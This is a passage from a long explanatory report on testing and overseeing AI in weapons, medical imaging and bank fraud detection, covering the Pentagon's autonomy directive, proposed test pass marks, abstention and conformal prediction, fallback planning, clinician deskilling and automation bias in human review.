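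At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, limits engagements in time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target. They also check the plans for testing. By the second review, they need to see completed tests in realistic conditions, trained operators, a working arrangement for monitoring and a finished legal review. A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what they approved.

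Many systems don't need this review:

| System | Directive's testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| New autonomous weapon for attacking people or vehicles | Apply | Twice |
| Supervised weapon that protects a staffed base or crewed ship from incoming drones or missiles | Apply | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed vehicle or vessel from equipment such as drones | Apply | Exempt |
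| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Apply | Exempt |
| Semi-autonomous missile or drone | Apply | Exempt |
| Separate software that ranks targets for people | Don't apply | Exempt |

The exemption for base defence makes sense because a crew facing a missile salvo has only seconds to respond, and the missiles have nobody on board. But an interceptor that mistakes an airliner for a drone can kill hundreds of people, so the testing rules are very important for these systems.

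The Pentagon's deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The military must still test the weapon and review its legality, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that it has done both. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver can last, and adding a time limit would be an easy improvement.

### Targeting software outside the directive

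The directive leaves a much bigger gap for separate decision-support software, which it doesn't count as a weapon system. Such software needs neither the senior review nor the testing in Section 3. If engineers put its recognition model inside a missile that pursues only targets an operator has selected, the testing rules apply but the senior review still doesn't.

*Defining Autonomy*, from Bondar's think tank, CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The gap is likely to grow. NDTV reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" for battle management, decision support and targeting. Agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. If one agent summarises intelligence and another proposes a strike, testing each alone can miss an error that the first passes to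 the second.

CSIS is right that the testing rules should cover all software that nominates targets, because a wrongly nominated house is in the same danger whether the model runs in a missile or on an office server. But sending every such program through senior review would be less sensible. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and four of its busiest officials can't seriously examine every update. It would be better to save senior review for new kinds of use.

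For now, projects outside the directive depend more on the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets from 2021, which encourage verification and oversight but are not binding. In the congressional watchdog's survey of ten AI projects, officials on four said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ. Officials on six had identified risks in operational use, which is partly encouraging because it shows that those projects had checked for risks.

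The office that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). This also affects weapons, because the directive relies on the same plan to define "robust AI".

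### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also contains the rules on doubt about targets, requires a state to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. One question in this review is whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target.

The legal assessment of a learned model depends on its error rates, which vary with the conditions and may change with every update, whereas the assessment of a rifle hardly changes over its life. Lawyers therefore need test results for each condition, and they need to repeat the assessment after major retraining. If engineers have tested a model only in deserts, a lawyer has little basis for approving its use in a city.

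Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their reviews. It's also debatable whether software that only nominates targets is a "means or method of warfare". If commanders rely on the software to decide what to strike, there is a good argument that it is.

The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons that go to senior review need a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding.

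Britain is bound by Article 36, and its Ministry of Defence uses military lawyers to review weapons at several stages of procurement. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it. It therefore covers a program that ranks targets even if the program can't fire anything. That scope is more sensible than the American one, although JSP 936 doesn't set a maximum error rate for targeting either.

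### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office later regained some of its staff.

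The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025, or about 1.4 per authorised civilian post before the cut and nearly six after it. These posts include administrators but not military staff. Remaining staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff have an interest in the size of their own office, but a fourfold increase in programmes per post would be hard to absorb.

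The April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. But it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it doesn't supply. The only edition available to the public dates from 2018. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames.

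The White House memorandum of June set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09, which apparently passed with no public revision. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Common methods would be an improvement, because buyers could finally compare two systems. But White House officials will review the methods before any publication, so outsiders may never see them.

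The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put much of the directive into law, making the existing review process a legal requirement and specifying criteria for testing (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, which would help testers see why a nomination went wrong. The bill would also make the independent test office responsible for checking that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

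The same draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would exist to get these systems into use, and it would also help judge whether they are ready. Its testers would know the equipment well, but they would have less incentive than outside testers to report that it doesn't work. The draft is not law, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for a new command looked tenuous in early December.

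### The counter-drone memo

The Pentagon's new approach is clearest for weapons that stop drones. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told approving officials to reuse test results and safety measures that another service or agency has already accepted, according to ExecutiveGov. He also told them to grant interim approval when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Under the memo, lawyers should normally finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. If an official doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

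The memo also treats delay as a risk. Anyone who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of drone defence. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". In its press release, reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department stresses that the rules on operational use haven't changed.

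Reusing evidence is reasonable when the new situation is close enough to the old one. If one service has shown that a launcher doesn't explode when dropped, another gains little by repeating the test. Evidence about recognition and interference is harder to reuse because the results depend more on the environment. A jammer that passed in an empty desert may disrupt aircraft near an airport, and a camera that can tell drones from birds in Arizona may be less accurate with the seagulls at a naval base. The memo allows services to repeat a safety review if a "material change" creates a new risk. Officials should count a move to a new environment as a material change unless they have evidence that it makes no difference.

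Delay can lead to deaths, so officials should weigh it when deciding whether to approve a system. But requiring a signed explanation only for refusals would push them towards approval. They should have to sign one for either decision and name the tests they relied on.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's strongest argument against long test programmes is that other countries learned to fight with drones faster than it did. Emil Michael, its research chief, said in November 2026 that Ukraine and Russia had caught the United States "flat-footed". He put the US stockpile at about 500,000 drones, compared with the eight to ten million that Ukraine expects to build this year (Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*). A three-year test programme may certify a drone that the enemy learned to jam in the first year. Unauthorised drones have also been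 flying over US bases, where commanders can't wait for a perfect defence.

Michael also said that the military still uses AI conservatively and develops targets mainly from intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work. If so, weak testing is less dangerous today than critics fear. But an AI targeting system was used in planning the strike that hit the school in Minab.

Critics mostly object to fielding weapons before anyone knows their faults, rather than to speed itself. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, and that good testing helps operators understand a system's limits. The objection is partly a military one, because soldiers also suffer when a weapon fails.

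GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an earlier watchdog report, supports a middle course. It found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and that the Pentagon could speed up its purchases by copying more of their methods. On this view, the delay comes from running a single large test at the end, when faults are expensive to fix. Cutting testers would do little to reduce that delay, because frequent small tests need people too.

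Early use is also much easier to justify for some systems than for others. A gun that shoots down drones over a base protects people who are in danger now, and most of its mistakes destroy equipment. When software is used to recommend buildings for attack, there is usually more time to decide, and mistakes kill the people inside. A commander can reasonably accept a half-tested anti-drone gun in an emergency, but a lack of evidence about the software is a reason to keep using human analysts.

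### Tests before use

No government is known to use these exact pass marks, and some would be expensive to reach. The pass marks apply to any system that nominates or selects targets for attack, whether or not it is legally a weapon. Defences against incoming drones and missiles need their own versions that cover aircraft and birds instead of buildings.

1. Testers who work for neither the developer nor the unit that wants the system choose the test cases and keep them secret. A developer that has seen the cases can tune the model to them.

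2. The system finds vehicles in each season, terrain and type of weather in which commanders plan to use it. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 different vehicles per condition. If sensitivity in any condition is more than 10 points below the clear-weather figure, commanders don't use the system in that condition.

3. It nominates none of 3,000 different homes, schools, clinics and other civilian buildings in places like the intended area of use. This supports an error rate below one in 1,000. In a city with 100,000 such buildings, that could still mean 100 wrong nominations, so the system needs the later tests as well.

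4. A red team spends at least a month trying to defeat it with decoys, camouflage and altered vehicles. Any trick that makes the system nominate a civilian object blocks its use until the developer fixes the problem and the red team has tried again.

5. Testers plant 300 outdated, mislabelled or contradictory records in realistic exercises. None should lead to an approved strike, which supports a failure rate below 1%.

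6. Testers jam or falsify navigation, communications and each sensor, separately and together, at different points in a mission. In 300 varied runs, no weapon should attack anything outside the approved area or target group. Most runs can be simulated if a sample of live flights gives matching results.

7. The officers who will use the system work full shifts at one and a half times the busiest expected rate. A similar team handles the same cases without the software. To show that the software halves wrong approvals from 5% to 2.5%, each team needs about 900 civilian cases. If the software merely makes the team faster, with more wrong approvals, it fails.

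8. Lawyers receive the results for every condition, including failures, and state where commanders may use the system. A move to a new region, a new class of target or a retrained model sends it back through the affected tests.

9. An emergency waiver lasts no more than 90 days and names the tests that are missing. It can't cover the tests on civilian buildings or outdated records, because the people who would bear those errors gain nothing from the hurry.

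## What should a system do when it is unsure or stops working?

When a system is unsure about a case, it can abstain, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a fallback. For example, a radiologist reads the scan alone, a bank asks the cardholder for a code, or a drone turns back. If the software crashes, the fallback has to handle every case instead of a few hard ones.

### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

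The simplest way to abstain is to set a minimum confidence and pass on every case below it. A higher minimum means fewer errors among the answered cases but more work for people. Suppose that software sorts 1,000 nodules into benign and malignant (invented figures):

| Nodules answered | Passed to a radiologist | Errors among the answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 900 | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
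| 700 | 300 | 14 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

The 100 least certain nodules account for half of the errors, so passing them to a radiologist makes sense if the radiologist makes fewer mistakes on them. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because these nodules are probably hard for people too. If the radiologist gets 20 of them wrong, the total falls from 80 errors to 60, not to 40. Cutting the software's answers from 700 to 500 is harder to justify, because the software makes only nine errors on those 200 nodules, and a radiologist who is wrong about 5% of them would make ten.

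*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) traces the theory of this trade-off to early work by Chow. It also describes Geifman and El-Yaniv's later method for choosing a minimum confidence that keeps the error rate below a set limit with high probability.

How often a system needs to abstain varies a lot. For brain tumour scans, *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 96.3% on all cases and 98.0% on the most certain 95%. Out of 1,000 scans, that is about 37 errors if the software answers every case and 19 if it withholds its 50 least certain answers, so about 18 of those 50 would have been wrong. In tests on chest X-rays, *AT-CXR* (2025) reports that four ordinary classifiers could answer only 59–69% of cases while keeping the share of wrong answers to 5% or less. The paper's own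 triage system answered more than 98% at that error rate.

### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A confidence score is least reliable when the input is unlike anything in the training data. A model trained to recognize only launchers and delivery trucks has to divide its confidence between those two labels, so it might label a combine harvester a launcher with 95% confidence.

One remedy is to train several models separately and check whether they agree. They usually give similar answers on familiar cases and differ more where the training data gave them little guidance. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a network from different random starting points to suggest which thyroid nodules needed a biopsy. If the five disagreed too much or gave a middling probability, the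 image went to a radiologist. When the images came from the same collection as the training data, 31% went to a radiologist, and only 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules got a suggestion of no biopsy. When the images came from another collection, 83.7% went to a radiologist.

This is better than guessing, but a clinic that had planned for 31 reviews per 100 images would need 84. The software's probabilities also became much less reliable, with the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies rising from about 1 percentage point to 19.

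Another remedy is to compare new images with known ones using the network's internal representation, which is a long list of numbers for each image. A detector can flag any image whose numbers lie far from those of every known type. The National Academies committee explains that this can't work perfectly because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. If length alone separates launchers from trucks, the network may never learn to represent windows, and a school bus of the right length will get almost the same numbers as a launcher.

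Detectors may also raise false alarms by mistaking difficult but ordinary cases for unfamiliar ones, according to *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026). Some methods suit only certain diseases. *SpatialUQ* (2026) presents a method for estimating uncertainty for chest X-rays, but advises against relying on it for small, local findings such as nodules, or when the images differ severely from the training data.

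Ordinary code can catch known problems without a learned detector. A scanner records slice thickness in the image file, so one line of code can reject 5-millimetre slices. A bank can check whether all of a payment's data arrived on time. Developers should add these checks first, since they take little work and are rarely wrong. The National Academies committee points out that a learned check on operating conditions, such as a camera system that looks for fog, makes errors of its own.

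If there is time, the system can gather more information instead of stopping. The committee gives the example of a car that slows down and moves closer when it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. Similarly, a hospital can rebuild a scan in thinner slices if it has kept the raw data. But a drone that moves closer may be shot down.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses a model's uncertainty by returning a set of answers instead of one. The set is guaranteed to contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate that the user chooses. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as new cases are exchangeable with the past cases used for calibration. Roughly, this means that if the old and new cases were shuffled together, no one could tell which were new.

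Suppose a hospital has 99 past scans with known diagnoses, none of them from the training data, and chooses α = 10%. For each scan it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scans, this is the 90th score. Say it is 0.85. For each new scan, the software then returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model calls a nodule 95% likely to be benign, the set contains only "benign". At 70%, it contains both "benign" and "malignant", and a radiologist has to decide.

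If the new scan is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is at most 0.85 and the set includes the correct answer.

The guarantee holds only on average across all patients, which is a serious weakness when cancer is rare. If 1% of people have cancer, sets that include the correct diagnosis for 91% of healthy people and no cancer patients are still correct for 90.1% of people overall. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports that, in tests on skin lesions, the sets included the correct diagnosis more often than promised for harmless moles and less often than promised for melanomas. A hospital could calibrate separately on cancers, but a 95% guarantee would require at least 19 of them, which would mean screening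 about 1,900 people. With fewer cancers, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the software would have to include "malignant" in every set.

Conformal prediction is also a poor way to decide when to abstain. Mehrtens and colleagues describe an extreme case with two possible answers, in which the software returns both answers for 90% of cases and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. It meets a 90% guarantee because the correct answer is among those returned 90% of the time, yet it is wrong whenever it gives only one answer. The sets of answers can also be unhelpful when there are more than two possibilities. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested the method on cervical cell images and found that the sets reliably contained the correct diagnosis but often included unlikely ones.

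The approach seems more useful for setting a detector's threshold. In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) used a variant that limits the average share of nodules missed per scan. The user lowers the threshold until the miss rate on the calibration scans is slightly under the limit. With 100 scans and a limit of 10%, the miss rate has to be 9.1% or less. The detector found 91.35% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false positives per scan. Hulsman and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tuning often leads to nearly the same threshold. The variant adds a guarantee that the average miss rate will stay within the limit, which again requires calibration scans that are representative of future ones.

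### Why the guarantee fails under distribution shift

The proof depends on a new score being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that produces blurrier images. The model now gives the correct answer a low probability more often, so more of the new scores rank near the top. If 30% of them exceed 0.85 instead of 10%, the sets contain the correct answer only 70% of the time.

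In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) measured such a drop. They calibrated several models on retinal photographs from one Indian hospital, aiming for each model's sets of possible grades to include the correct one for 90% of images, and tested them on photographs from another Indian clinic. One model's sets contained the correct grade of diabetic eye disease for 90.5% of the hospital's images but only 65.7% of the clinic's. For severe disease, the figure was 30.2%. A method that returned only neighbouring grades produced larger sets and raised the figure to 71%, still far below the target.

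The guarantee can fail when a disease becomes more or less common, even if the images look the same. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this by changing only the proportion of tumours in a set of tissue images. The guarantee also failed on images from new clinics, but recalibrating on 1,000 of those images restored it. Recalibration also worked in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, where recalibrating on 1,000 outside images gave 90.2% coverage on another 1,000, against a target of 90%.

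A hospital can therefore restore the average guarantee by labelling enough local scans, although 1,000 screening scans would include only about ten cancers. A bank has plenty of payments but learns about many frauds weeks later, so its calibration data are always out of date. An army can't rely on the guarantee at all, because the enemy has strong reason to make new targets look different from earlier ones.

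### When the lung software stops

Working without the system is easiest in lung screening, because radiologists can read scans themselves. But in the American reader study described earlier, radiologists without software needed almost half an hour more per 100 scans and found fewer cancers. A second radiologist could catch some of the missed cancers, but this would take more staff time. If the fault is in the image, the patient can have another scan, which means more radiation and a longer wait.

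The more work the software does, the harder it is to replace. The Stockholm pilot suggested that software could clear about half of a hospital's scans. If a hospital let it do so and cut staff to match, the remaining staff would have nearly twice as much work when the software failed. The scans could wait a few days, but not months. In Germany, where the rules require computer-assisted detection on every screening scan, a programme might have to postpone its readings even if radiologists were available.

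### When the bank has no fraud score

If a bank's fraud model returns no score, the bank can apply simpler rules, such as declining large payments from countries where the customer has never shopped. If the bank's own systems are down, the card network can approve or decline payments for it, within limits the bank has set beforehand. This is known as stand-in processing. For online purchases, the bank can also ask cardholders to authenticate themselves, unless the outage has taken down the service that sends the codes.

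Approving every payment and declining every payment both do harm, but usually not equally. In the first section's example, 1,000 of a million payments were fraudulent. If each fraud costs $100 and each false decline costs $5, approving everything costs $100,000 and declining everything costs almost $5 million. Approving everything remains cheaper until fraud reaches the 4.8% threshold calculated earlier, nearly 50 times the normal rate of 0.1%.

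Criminals may notice the outage, however, or may have caused it. Large payments are also riskier, since each fraud costs more. A sensible default is to approve small payments and authenticate large ones, declining any the cardholder can't confirm. The bank should make exceptions for essentials, because a declined payment can leave someone with only one card stranded at a petrol station, a much greater harm than the average cost of $5 suggests.

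### When a weapon loses contact or reaches its limits

Under the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons should complete their engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive is less clear about lost communications, but a weapon with no radio link can't get that input, so it has to end the engagement.

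The 2023 text has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact while still inside its limits. It mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets for themselves after losing contact. The 2023 definitions partly cover this case. A drone designed to choose its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption from senior review that applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

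Operator-supervised weapons are a harder case because the operator can't step in if the link breaks. This suggests that such a weapon should stop by itself when it loses contact. The pending update to the directive should state this explicitly, since the current version doesn't.

Limits on area also work only if the weapon can determine its position. If jamming blocks the satellite navigation of a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone could be 17 kilometres from its last known position after ten minutes. Jamming doesn't stop an onboard clock, so a time limit is a useful backup. Even aborting carries some risk, because an armed drone has to come down somewhere, so planners should choose the place before launch.

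Holding fire isn't always safe either, because a missile attack can kill the people the weapon is meant to protect. If ten missiles will arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the operator can approve only six. The directive allows for such situations, since its definition of minimising failure rules out reducing risk "by never engaging targets". For base defence, the crew could authorise the weapon in advance to keep firing at small, fast objects heading for the base, and to hold fire on everything else until a person decides.

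### Do people keep the skills they need?

Reading scans without software is a good fallback only if radiologists can still do it well after years of using software. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software ran only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without it in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed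 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have become less attentive without the software, but other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may therefore have hurried, but there is no record of how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

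The detection rate with the software switched on was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% recorded before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. But the rates with and without the software would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but this can't fully settle the question. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous type, found per examination hardly changed.

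Later studies have not found the same decline, though none repeated the Polish design exactly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it. A fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, is still within the confidence interval. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it, but their rate did not change significantly from start to finish after adjustment for differences between patients.

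Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That is reassuring for a hospital that gives up its software permanently, but doctors facing a sudden breakdown are more like the Polish doctors.

A Japanese hospital put software in half of its examination rooms, and *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in the other rooms between 2021 and 2023. However, doctors may have improved with practice over those three years, which could hide a loss.

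Trainees may be more at risk than experienced doctors, because they might never learn to work unaided. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the centres that got the AI software, but an accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to rely on it, which would hide their lack of skill until it was removed. The study did not measure how well trainees performed without the software.

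A lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is therefore unproven, but a short-term loss is plausible enough to test for. The same concern applies to analysts who would have to write fraud rules or search drone footage by hand during an outage.

### What a fallback drill should measure

Hospitals, banks and armies can test their fallbacks by switching the software off in a controlled way, without telling staff exactly when.

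| | Lung screening | Card payments | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time until radiologists know the software is off | Time until the rules or the network take over | Time until the crew know what the weapon is doing |
| Errors | Known cancers missed, and false alarms | Fraud approved and genuine payments refused, in dollars | Shots outside the limits, and incoming missiles not intercepted |
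| Capacity | Scans still unread at the end of the day | Codes sent and calls answered per minute | Targets handled per minute |
| Recovery | Scans that need another reading | Payments to refund or dispute | Time until the crew can safely restart the system |

The drill should test the fallback under difficult conditions. A bank can run the payments from a past attack through its simple rules, and then turn off the model for 1% of live cards for an hour. A fallback that works against one missile may fail against ten, so a missile-defence crew should practise against a simulated salvo.

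To test radiologists, the hospital can add old scans with known diagnoses to a session they read without the software. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% takes about 385 readings of cancers before the software is installed and as many afterwards. Ten radiologists could provide these by reading about 40 cancers each in each period. That is enough to judge the team but not any one radiologist. The hospital should collect the first set of readings before it installs the software, because it can't collect them later.

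## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Radiologists, fraud analysts and targeting officers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes even when it is running normally. How many they catch depends partly on their skill and partly on whether they tend to make the same mistakes as the software.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose that software misses 20% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the radiologist also misses 30% of the cancers that the software missed, so 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, get past both. But if the radiologist misses 80% of the cancers that the software missed, 16% get past both, which is hardly better than the software alone. In general,

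share missed by both = share the software misses × share of those that the person also misses.

Real results can be worse, because the radiologist may dismiss a cancer that the software found. The same multiplication gives the number of false alarms that pass review. If a targeting system wrongly nominates 20 houses and the reviewing officer approves 80% of them, 16 houses become targets.

People and software miss the same cases for two main reasons. Some cases are hard for anybody, such as a faint tumour behind a rib. People may also follow the software's answer when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Hiding the answer until the person has made a judgment can reduce automation bias, but it doesn't make a faint tumour easier to see.

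The LungIMPACT trial of X-ray software shows how large the overlap can be. Woznitza and colleagues sorted the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer by what the software and the human report had concluded:

| | Report abnormal | Report normal |
|---|---|---|
| Software abnormal | 450 | 53 |
| Software normal | 22 | 33 |

The software classified 55 of these X-rays as normal, and the reports classified 86 as normal. Both classified 33 as normal, compared with the eight or nine expected if the two had been independent. The report was normal for 60% of the cancers the software missed and 11% of those it flagged. The people writing the reports could see the software's results, so automation bias may explain part of this. But some of the tumours were probably invisible on an X-ray, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

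Human reviewers and software can miss many of the same cases simply because those cases are difficult. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* describes breast-screening software that would have missed 223 cancers if a clinic had let it clear mammograms by itself. Radiologists in standard care had also missed 82 of them, or 37%, presumably without any influence from the software.

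### Radiologists who were given wrong answers

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by deliberately showing people wrong answers. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists did the first reading unaided. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had invented these results and made 12 of them wrong, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers. Six radiologists took part, and the analysis left out one who doubted the cover story.

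| Reading | Cancers missed when the "AI" wrongly said normal | False alarms when it wrongly said abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed about 3% of these cancers when reading alone, but 21–33% after the machine wrongly called them normal. The evidence that wrong results increase misses is convincing, but the size of the increase is very uncertain because each row covers only 20 readings, from five radiologists and four cancers. The radiologists also always did the reading with boxes last, so practice may explain some of its lower miss rate.

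*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast findings. A supposed AI system suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms and the wrong one for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

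These figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the system was simulated, and that few hospitals would keep software that was wrong 30% of the time. The mammograms being compared were also different, and some may have been harder to read. Experience seems to help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings on brain scans cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the false findings, although each group's figures come from just 30 readings.

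*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without a real model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist went wrong by adopting its error. That is a tenth of the model's mistakes, a far smaller share than in the earlier experiments. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108, because they may have made some of the same mistakes without help. The overall harm was small mainly because the model was wrong only 2.3% of the time. If it had been wrong 30% of the time, the same tendency to follow it would have harmed about 3% of readings instead of 0.2%.

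Better software may also make people less watchful, because a reviewer who has seen a long run of correct answers has less reason to check the next one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

### When people overrule a correct machine

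People sometimes overrule software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either AI or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. But the reviewing radiologists also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because AI raised more false alarms than human first readers did.

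How software presents a correct answer seems to affect how much people distrust it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares two AI systems that gave physicians diagnostic reasoning. Physicians trusted wrong outputs at similar rates, 24% for one system and 27% for the other, but distrusted correct outputs at rates of 5% and 53%, respectively. The 53% figure represents only 37 cases.

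Because of both errors, adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily improve on the software alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI working alone. The trial used general medical cases, and hospitals have other reasons to involve a physician. Even so, anyone who claims that human review makes a system safer should have to provide evidence.

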